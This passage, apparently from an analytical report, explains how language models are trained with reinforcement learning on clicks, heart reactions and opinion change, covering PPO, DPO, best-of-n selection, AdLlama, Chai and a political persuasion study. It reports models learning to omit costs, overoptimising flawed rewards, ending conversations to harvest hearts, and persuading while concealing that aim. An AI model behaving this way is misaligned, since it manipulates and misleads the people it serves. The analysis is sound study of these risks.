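θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, of which there may be billions, and π_θ(y | x) is, as before, the probability of text y in situation x. The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x), is the direction in which to change θ so that the logarithm of this probability rises fastest. A is the advantage, which is the text's score minus the score expected in that situation. The algorithm averages over the sampled texts and moves θ a small step along g. Texts that beat expectations become more probable, and texts that fall short become less so.

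Suppose the model can write two versions of a proposal for a flood barrier, one that states the costs and one that omits them, and it writes each with probability 0.5. The reward model gives 0 to the version that states the costs and 1 to the version that omits them. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the audience prefers the version that omits them in 73 per cent of comparisons.

The expected score is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for omitting the costs and −0.5 for stating them. In this example, a single number θ, which starts at 0, sets the probability of omission to σ(θ). Raising θ increases the log-probability of omitting the costs at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the log-probability of stating them at the same rate. Multiplying each rate by its advantage gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for omitting and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for stating, so the average, g, is 0.25. Increasing θ by 0.25 raises the probability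 of omission from 0.50 to 0.56. Further steps move it towards 1, because the formula has no term that would hold it at a lower value.

### What the clip does to one update

Writing and scoring texts is expensive, so developers want to use each batch for several updates. With the basic formula, Schulman and colleagues explain, this often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. PPO removes the incentive for large changes. Let ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x), where π_old is the model that wrote the batch. PPO then maximises

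L = average of min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest limit. A common choice of ε is 0.2.

In the flood barrier example, raising the probability of omission from 0.5 to 0.6 makes ρ equal to 1.2, and the term for that version is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. At a probability of 0.7, ρ would be 1.4, but the clipped term would still be 0.6, so raising the probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective. Similarly, lowering the probability of the version with the costs increases the objective only until that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If an update mistakenly made omission rarer, the minimum would select the unclipped term, so the gradient would still favour raising the probability of omission again.

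One batch therefore raises the probability of omission to about 0.60. The second can raise it to 0.72, the third to 0.86, and the fourth to any value up to 1. The clip limits how fast the probability changes but doesn't affect where it ends up. Even the limit on speed isn't strict, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a firm constraint on each update. In a language model, the ratio also usually applies to each token rather than to the whole text. If ten tokens each become 20 per cent more probable, the text containing them becomes about six times as probable.

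Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε set to 0.2, but −0.39 without clipping or any other limit on policy updates, largely because the trained policy did far worse than an untrained one on one task.

### The KL penalty and the final result

To control where training ends, developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the texts that the new model writes. Training then maximises

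average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution, which earlier researchers had derived:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the flood barrier example, both versions start at 0.5, so only the exponentials affect the result. With β = 0.5, the exponentials are e⁰ = 1 for stating the costs and e² ≈ 7.39 for omitting them, so the probability of omission is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88. With β = 0.1, the second exponential is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability of omission is above 0.999. The model would then state the costs about once in 22,000 appeals, even though stating them won more than a quarter of comparisons.

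At β = 1 the model would omit the costs 73 per cent of the time, matching the audience's preference. Any smaller β exaggerates that preference. At β = 0.1, a model trained on an audience that preferred omission by only 55 to 45 would omit the costs 88 per cent of the time.

The penalty measures how much the probabilities have changed, whatever the change means to readers. Switching entirely from one version to the other produces a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69, and a change of tone could produce as much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same point more generally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, noting that very small, targeted changes can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

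### Other ways to use the same results

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler. The charity discards the losing appeals and trains the model to imitate the winners. If each test compared the two versions of the flood barrier appeal directly, 73 per cent of the winners, and then of the retrained model's appeals, would omit the costs. One round would reproduce the audience's preference, but a second, with pairs that the retrained model wrote, would exaggerate it by raising the figure to 82 per cent.

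Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n drafts each time, and the charity sends the one with the highest score. The charity sends a text that states the costs only if all n drafts state them, which has a probability of 0.5ⁿ. With three drafts, the probability that the sent text omits the costs is 0.875, about the same as after training with β = 0.5. With twelve drafts, the number in the 2025 *Science* study, it is 0.9998. Selection can therefore make the omission nearly as consistent as training can, but only while the charity keeps selecting.

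Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of these methods, it uses exactly the same pairs as the longer route. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

When they put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z(x) cancels, because it is the same for both texts. That leaves a loss that contains only the model and the reference:

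−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

If omission wins 73 per cent of the pairs, DPO has the same optimum as before, 0.88 at β = 0.5. But if omission wins every pair, the loss keeps falling as the probability of omission approaches 1, whatever β is. This can happen when each pair summarises a large test, since even a slightly better text then wins almost every time. A reward model fitted to the same pairs has the same problem, because the gap between the two texts' rewards can keep growing.

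Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) resembles PPO but calculates the advantage differently. It samples a group of texts for the same situation, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four, if two texts score 1 and two score 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages are the same if the scores are 0.51 and 0.50. Trivial differences can therefore influence training as much as large ones, which is risky if the trivial differences are mostly errors in the reward model. *Beyond Quality* (2025) uses GRPO with a KL penalty to train a model that writes ad headlines.

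| Method, in the flood barrier example | Probability of omitting the costs |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning on winners, one round | 0.73 |
| Best of 3 | 0.88 |
| Best of 12 | 0.9998 |
| PPO or DPO at the optimum, β = 1 | 0.73 |
| PPO or DPO at the optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.88 |
| PPO or DPO at the optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 |

Chen and colleagues compared some of these methods on live shoppers. Relative to human titles, fine-tuning on winners raised the click-through rate by 0.9 per cent and DPO raised it by 3.5 per cent. The 4.8 per cent rise came from a version of DPO that gave more weight to pairs with larger differences in click rate, and halved a pair's weight if the same text did not also win in a second, identical test. The researchers did not include PPO because they considered clicks too noisy and too delayed to train an explicit reward model.

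### Offline and online training

In offline training, all human responses come from finished tests. PPO still generates new texts, but the reward model scores them and no visitor sees them. Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama's training as a single offline round. In online training, people see the model's new texts, and their responses become the next rewards.

Online training can correct a reward model that overrates a new style, because visitors soon fail to respond to it. It can also find styles that past campaigns never used. But it needs a very large audience, since each visitor provides only one noisy reward. If omitting the costs raises the signing rate from 30 to 32 per cent, the rule of thumb gives about 8,600 visitors per version to detect the difference reliably. Visitors would also be reading appeals that nobody at the charity had checked, unless the charity slowed the process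 to read them first.

Organisations can also alternate between testing a batch of the model's texts and training on the results. Chen and colleagues completed one such cycle. They showed a million candidate titles for 200,000 products to 5 per cent of the platform's traffic for two weeks, which gave them 500,000 training pairs. An earlier attempt with 50,000 pairs had produced a model whose titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1 per cent of products, probably because of products with few views. DPO models trained on pairs with at most 100 views ranked 52.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 57.6 per cent for pairs with more than 500.

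Delayed responses are a problem particularly for online PPO. If the charity measures opinions a week after the conversation, π_old is a week out of date when the reward arrives. If other updates have already made a successful text more than 20 per cent more probable, clipping stops that text from influencing the update. The charity can wait a week between updates or, as with a bandit, use clicks as the reward instead.

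### Credit in a long conversation

A visitor may exchange ten messages with the assistant and sign at the end. The signature provides a single reward for the whole conversation, but training has to determine which of the assistant's messages to make more probable. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. PPO normally handles it with a value function V, another model that estimates the eventual reward from the conversation so far.

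Suppose the assistant sends four messages. Before each one, V estimates the chance of a signature, giving 0.22, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.40. After the fourth, the visitor signs, for a reward of 1. One method credits each message with the change in the estimate that follows it, which gives 0.03, −0.01, 0.16 and 0.60. Another subtracts each estimate from the final reward, which gives 0.78, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.60. The first method depends on V being accurate. If an early exaggeration makes a signature more likely but V's next estimate doesn't reflect it, a later message gets the credit. The second method credits the exaggeration, but it also credits every harmless or useless message in the conversation, and it takes a great many conversations to tell them apart. The PPO paper describes a formula that combines the two methods, with a setting, λ, that controls the mix.

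To avoid the cost of real conversations, Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use a second language model as the listener. The persuading model has 3 billion parameters. Its reward, given at the end of each episode, is the value to the persuader of the listener's final stance, minus the value expected before any message. Training increased its success, including with listener models it had not trained on. To check the set-up, 45 people read transcripts and judged whether a simulated listener had changed its mind in a reasonable way. This gives some support for using the simulated listener, but it doesn't establish that the trained model would persuade people. Cheng and You also mention earlier work in which a model's ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgements poorly.

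### When the score rises and the outcome falls

A reward model trained on last year's tests can become less accurate as audiences change. How quickly this happens depends on the setting. Jung and An trained a model on Upworthy tests from before October 2014, and it still predicted most of the clear winners over the following months. But in the US campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, features that worked in 2018 often did not work in 2020. The language model's own messages may also change the audience, for example if readers tire of a phrase it repeats everywhere.

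Reward models also fail when the audience stays the same. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write headlines that maximised a sensationalism score, but it produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. In a more recent study of marketing headlines, *From What Works to Why It Works*, standard fine-tuning on A/B tests raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent. As a remedy, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) propose in *Why it Works* that a language model suggest why some texts succeed, and that the explanations that survive testing guide the training.

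Gao and colleagues gave the first careful measurements of this problem, which they call overoptimisation. Asking people to judge enough texts would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the public and treated its score as the true score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices, then used PPO or best-of-n selection to raise the scores that the smaller models gave. The true score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

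For best-of-n selection, the true score followed the curve R = d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.6 for 12 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it extrapolated accurately to 60,000. For PPO, the curve was R = d(a − b log d).

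The winner's curse explains only part of this. If the reward model's errors were random and normally distributed, a fixed share of every increase in its score would be real, just as a fixed share of a winning message's lead is real. The true score would rise more slowly than predicted but never fall. The decline must therefore have another cause, probably that training leads the model to write texts unlike any in the pairs, where the reward model's errors can be large and all in the same direction.

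Larger reward models and more data improved the result, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping earlier would have, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings. During AdLlama's training, the score kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive, so Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model and some human ratings to pick an earlier version of the model.

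Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for PPO fit the results well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. They treat the possible texts as having normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation s, the same assumption as in the earlier calculation of what picking a winner gains. With a KL divergence of at most K and M comparisons, the average gain cannot exceed

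s × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of all texts that are relevant to a given situation. If s is 1 pp and K is 5, the gain is at most 3.2 pp, however good the reward model is. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. More data raises the limit slowly. If every text is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by a little under 40 per cent.

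In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the public, and the best true score grew roughly as the square root of log M, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well. An AI judge supplied the true score, as in the two earlier studies of these curves, so we still don't know at what point training on a real audience's responses would start to backfire.

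The flood barrier model would still omit the costs if it were trained with a better reward model. The audience prefers the version without them, so the reward model's higher score for that version is correct. More data would only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

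## Models trained on clicks and reactions from real users

Meta trained AdLlama much as the charity might train its assistant, by turning test results into pairs, fitting a reward model and then updating a language model with PPO. AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a tool in Meta's advertising software. An advertiser types the text of an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run. Wang, Gu and colleagues, in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, had already used reinforcement learning to make ads more attractive without spoiling the user's experience. Meta tested AdLlama in a large randomised experiment on Facebook.

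### How Meta trained AdLlama

The training data came from an older tool, Multiple Text Options, in which advertisers enter several texts for the same ad and Meta's software tests them automatically. The developers paired variations that had the same image, target audience and product, and differed only in the main text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, which gave them about 7 million pairs of texts, all written by people.

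The developers attribute the difference in click-through rate within each pair directly to the wording. But if Meta's delivery system showed the two texts to different kinds of people, as it did in El Fraihi and colleagues' trial, some texts won because they reached people who click more.

The reward model's accuracy of about 57 per cent is better than it looks, because chance decides the winner of many tests of this size. Predicting clicks from wording is also hard. *LOLA* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the winning Upworthy headline, and the model did only slightly better than chance. A weak reward model can still be useful for training, because its random errors tend to cancel out over many texts while a consistent preference adds up.

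The developers started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released in 2023. They trained it on about 5.5 million ad texts that people had written, using PPO to maximise

average of [r(x, y) − α × length(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here length(y) is the number of tokens in the text and α is the penalty per token. The developers added this penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. If α were 0.01, for example, a text with 50 extra tokens would lose 0.5 points. The longer text would then score higher overall only if the reward model predicted that it would beat the shorter one in more than 62 per cent of tests. The formula has no term for accuracy, so checking whether an ad is true is left to the advertiser and any other controls Meta applies.

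### The test on Facebook

For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen US advertisers and a model trained to imitate a curated set of ads to another 17,632. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total. After adjusting for each advertiser's earlier click rate, budget, industry and other characteristics, the developers estimated that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent (p = 0.03).

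The size of the effect is uncertain, as the published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. The interval is wide despite the large number of ad views because Meta randomised advertisers rather than views, and ads from the same advertiser tend to perform similarly. Dividing total clicks by total views gave rates of 3.04 and 3.44 per cent for the two groups, a relative difference of 13 per cent (p = 0.005). The developers chose the smaller, adjusted estimate as their main result.

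Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, an increase of 18.5 per cent. They did not create more ads, so each ad had more variations. The developers take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, but it could also explain part of the 6.7 per cent increase in click-through rate. If Facebook's software shows the better variations more often, as it does in Multiple Text Options, an ad with more variations could get more clicks even if its texts are no better on average, because it is more likely to include a good one.

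Because both groups used a language model, the experiment measures what training on clicks adds to training by imitation, not how AdLlama's ads compare with ads that advertisers write without help. The developers call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which is true only if the additional people who clicked were about as likely to buy as the rest. They report clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations, but not purchases or changes in what people believe.

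Advertisers had to select each text in the test before the public saw it, but the training did not account for this step. The developers suggest that a future reward model could weight a text's click rate by the probability that advertisers will select it. The language model would then learn to write texts that appeal to both advertisers and the people who click. This could filter out misleading ads if the advertiser is honest, but it would reward texts that look acceptable at a glance if the advertiser doesn't read closely. The developers also propose using their method for emails, teaching materials and public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination.

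### Emails and headlines

Email suits this kind of training better than Facebook ads do in that the sender decides who receives which text, so no delivery system can choose a different audience for each version. In *Causal Alignment* (2024), Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned language models on A/B test results to write email subject lines. According to *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, the models' subject lines drew a higher click-through rate than those written by people.

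Without random assignment, a model can learn to copy features that accompany success but don't cause it. Erfan Loghmani demonstrates this in the same 2025 paper with answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the Monday answers, though the phrase had nothing to do with their scores, and trained models on the result. The original model used the word "Happy" in 1.1 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning by imitation, it appeared in 13.7 per cent, close to the one in seven answers that contained the phrase in the data. DPO exaggerated the pattern, raising the figure to 21.2 per cent.

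A company that trains a model on old sales records could make the same mistake. In Loghmani's example, a model trained on holiday rentals learns to write "affordable" because cheap homes attract more bookings, then uses the word to advertise a luxury property.

Randomised tests prevent this error but not all others. Sudhir, a marketing researcher at Yale who worked with Wang and Zhou on the idea of training models on explanations, presented results from Upworthy's headline tests in February 2026. Ordinary DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. In his slides, he illustrated the training data with two headlines about the death penalty, and attributed the 38 per cent higher click rate of one to its framing. But that headline had 26 clicks from 2,974 views and the other had 19 from 3,017. Two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such tests,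 but ordinary DPO still treats the one with the higher click rate as the winner.

*Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes how a social network tested and selected subject lines for its notification emails. ChatGPT and an older rule-based program each wrote a subject line for the same post, and each version went to a different group of users. The network trained a reward model to prefer the line with the higher click rate, then used it to judge ChatGPT's later suggestions. In a live test, ChatGPT without the reward model brought no more visits to the network than the rule-based program did.

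Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu, of the University of Chicago, also studied purchases. Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes their work with Wine Access, an online wine retailer that sent randomly chosen customers different emails. One email by Anthropic's Claude opened with a wine's 99-point rating and $40 price, while the company's own writers introduced a wine as one of the region's "must-have" reds. Both emails increased purchases. In another experiment, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, a model trained on the retailer's most successful emails from five years did about as well as the human writers. The model was still expected to be more profitable because its emails cost far less to produce, so a company can have good reason to adopt such a system even if it is no more persuasive than a copywriter.

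### Hearts as a reward

Companies that run chatbots can also train them on users' reactions. Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using these hearts to train a new version of the assistant. The replies that people reacted to were written by a chatbot, unlike AdLlama's training data, which came from human writers.

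Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, chosen so that 10 per cent had one, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict hearts. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the highest-scoring of the four replies it wrote to each prompt, with a KL penalty. This method is closer to repeated best-of-n selection followed by fine-tuning than to PPO. Two more reward models, based on expert annotators' judgements, scored replies for helpfulness and safety. Each training run took one to two days on 256 specialised processors.

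The reward model was good at predicting which version of the assistant people would prefer. Han and colleagues used it to score the replies of ten earlier versions to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of hearts in live tests. This is easier than predicting the better of two ads, because averaging over thousands of replies removes much of the error in individual scores. A company can use such a model to estimate how users will react to a new assistant before any of them try it.

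In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to a baseline model trained without using heart reactions or to one of two models trained with different weights on them. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Model | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
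| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The relative increases in hearts were 9.7 and 28 per cent. Han and colleagues calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt came from a different person, but a talkative user who likes giving hearts can count many times, so the true uncertainty is greater. The smaller increase, with a p-value of 0.034, might not remain significant after a correction, while the larger one is much clearer.

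The trained models wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, though their replies were no longer than before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. People often give a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. One reply to a user's greeting thanked them for the chat and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The hearts came from ordinary use and not from a randomised comparison of replies, so, as with "Happy Monday!", the training had picked up something that accompanied success.

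Other effects are harder to notice than a repeated "bye". The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on it did little to encourage accuracy. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety scores nevertheless fell by a similar amount in both trained models. In their introduction, Han and colleagues report an increase of up to 28 per cent in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but by their own measurements, the model that achieved this increase had lower scores for both.

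They chose hearts partly because hearts seemed to go with lasting satisfaction. If a new user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. But the aggressive model raised the share of hearted messages by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the same relationship would imply that the odds rose by only about 0.02 per cent. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training can produce more hearts, but almost no evidence that it served users better.

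### Chatbots selected for long conversations

An earlier system was optimised for longer conversations and returning users on Chai, an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, took their signals from people's normal use of the app, recording whether a user answered a message and whether the user pressed a button to get a different one.

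The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels and other literature because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. It wrote four candidates for each reply, and a much smaller reward model chose which one to send. The researchers did not train the chatbot itself on the reward model's scores. They described this selection method as a first step towards PPO and a convenient way to test the reward model.

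In their longest experiment, they assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three reward models or none, and followed them for thirty days. The table gives the relative changes compared with the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
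| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most was the least successful at bringing users back. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the other two is uncertain, but retention for this model is probably lower than for both.

More training data made selection more effective. With ten times as many examples, the gain in conversation length rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for a reward model ten times as large. The gain was still rising at 24 million examples. This favours companies that already have many users, because their conversations supply training data at almost no cost. Irvine and colleagues report a maximum increase in conversation length of 70 per cent in their summary, but the individual tests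 in the main text reach about 54 per cent.

Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14 per cent, but made each reply more expensive. Writing more candidates can also slow the chatbot down, and conversations became 3 per cent shorter when the researchers added a one-second delay. They kept to four candidates as a compromise.

The selection changed people's behaviour by getting more of them to return, although none of the chatbots had to argue for anything. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people stay because they enjoy the conversation. Their measures cannot distinguish a user who is having fun from one who is lonely and finds it hard to stop, and they did not test whether users' opinions or wellbeing changed.

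### Repeating the cycle

Training once on past reactions is different from repeating the charity's five steps. Chai's researchers planned to repeat them in a "data fly-wheel", where new conversations would alternately update the chatbot and the reward model, but in their experiments they only selected replies. Han and colleagues at Meta went further. They used heart reactions to a chatbot's messages to train a new chatbot, then tested it on users. They did not report a second round of training on the hearts from that test.

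AdLlama's developers also name repeated training on the model's own ads as a next step. In November 2025, one of them, Nikulkov, presented the method to software engineers as a way to customise generic models for specific tasks, in *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*. Meta does not appear to have published results from a version that learns continuously from live ads.

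Some papers describe a complete loop but don't test it on live users. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025) combines a language model that writes the content, a policy that decides what to show, a memory of earlier results and an actor-critic algorithm (a relative of PPO that also learns to estimate future rewards). It reports higher click rates than several other methods on a large dataset from the advertising company Criteo, and leaves deployment in a live system to future work. Any gain from new wording therefore depends on an estimate of how people would have reacted.

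The main obstacles to training continuously on live user reactions are probably not technical. Meta's training on heart reactions took a day or two, and its users supply new ones all the time. A company that trained this way would have little commercial reason to publish the details, so the lack of a published example in 2026 is only weak evidence that no such system is running.

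## Models trained or selected to change opinions

Measuring changes of opinion requires questioning people before and after each message, and usually paying them, whereas clicks, hearts and replies can be collected without asking anyone. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, also first author of the petition study, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a large study of opinion change by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several universities. The researchers had language models argue with people about politics, trained a reward model on the resulting changes of opinion, and used it to make later conversations more persuasive.

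### Three experiments on political opinions

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three online experiments with 42,357 UK adults. Many joined more than once, so together they took part 76,977 times. For each conversation, software picked one of 707 political statements, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants rated the statement on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked with a language model for two to ten turns and rated the statement again on the same scales. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants without revealing that aim, although the consent form had mentioned that they might talk with an AI. Most of the control group talked with a model about a harmless subject, such as dogs or working from home.

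The political conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions more than reading a message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 percentage points (pp), and a conversation with it by about 9.0 pp. For GPT-4.5, the shifts were 6.9 and 10.5 pp. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, or roughly 3 to 4 pp. Only the first experiment had this follow-up, so we don't know whether the effects of the optimised conversations in the later experiments lasted as long.

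### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The first experiment supplied the training data for the other two. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from it and cut each one off after every turn to make several partial conversations. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep the model from memorising the data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message and rating of the conversation. The resulting reward model works much like the value function in PPO.

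In the second and third experiments, the researchers used this reward model for best-of-n selection. Each time a participant sent a message, the writing model drafted 12 replies (20 in the third experiment), and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers did not run PPO or any other policy gradient method, so the writing model stayed the same, but the effect of selection accumulated over each conversation. Choosing among 12 drafts seven times gives a KL divergence of about 11, the same as choosing the best of about 160,000 complete conversations.

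Using a reward model to select among drafts increased the average persuasive effect of two open models, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 pp from a baseline of 7.3 pp. The study's preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 pp, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so anyone who wanted to avoid commercial models entirely would need an open reward model as well. That may be feasible, but the experiments did not test it.

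Commercial models gained much less from selection. It made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 pp) and added 0.80 pp in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 pp on a baseline of 9.8 pp. The researchers suspect that these models write such consistent replies that the reward model has little variation to select from. Extra drafts hardly make up for this, since going from 12 to 20 raises the expected score of the best draft only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. All the drafts for a reply came from the same prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that selecting among drafts from different prompts would work better.

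The researchers also fine-tuned the two Llama models on successful conversations from the first experiment. To find these, they discarded conversations by the weakest models and predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their earlier opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which opinions ended up furthest above the prediction, and trained on 9,270 of them. Fine-tuning increased persuasion by 0.26 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.23).

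One likely reason is that one person's change of mind is very weak evidence of how persuasive the conversation was. Suppose that the true effects of conversations have a standard deviation of 2 pp, and that everything else that makes one person shift more than another has a standard deviation of 15 pp. By the same calculation as for the winner's curse, the top quarter of conversations would measure about 19 pp above average, but only 0.3 pp of that would be real. Even a model that imitated those conversations perfectly would gain about as little as was measured in the experiment. A reward model is trained on equally noisy data, but it also learns from the conversations that failed and can average over all 56,283.

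### Size, personal details and facts

Among the 17 models that the researchers compared without persuasion training, larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training. The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and Grok-3 (9.1 pp), although both are probably much larger.

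The March version was also 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version of the same model across all the conditions of the third experiment. That is more than four times what selection by the reward model added to commercial models in the same experiment, so ordinary product development apparently changed a model's persuasiveness more than a deliberate attempt to increase it did. Because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training, nobody outside the company can say which change was responsible.

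In some conversations, the writing model or the reward model had access to the participant's initial rating and written explanation, and in the later experiments also to details such as age, party and education. Over all the methods, this information raised the effect slightly, by 0.43 pp (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Argyle and colleagues' experiment on tailoring was too small to detect a gain of this size.

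Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The most successful prompt was to rely on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to use two techniques of human campaigners, listening at length before arguing and appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple prompt. When instructed to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

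Hackenburg and colleagues see the number of claims as the main explanation for persuasion in their experiments. Comparing the prompts, they estimate that each additional claim is associated with a further 0.30 pp of opinion change, and that differences in the number of claims account for 44 per cent of the explainable variation between conditions. But the prompts also differ in tone and structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. The number of claims also explains little of the gain from using the reward model. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 pp each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 pp gain. Unless the claims in the selected drafts were unusually persuasive, most of the gain must have come from other features of those drafts.

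### More persuasion, less accuracy

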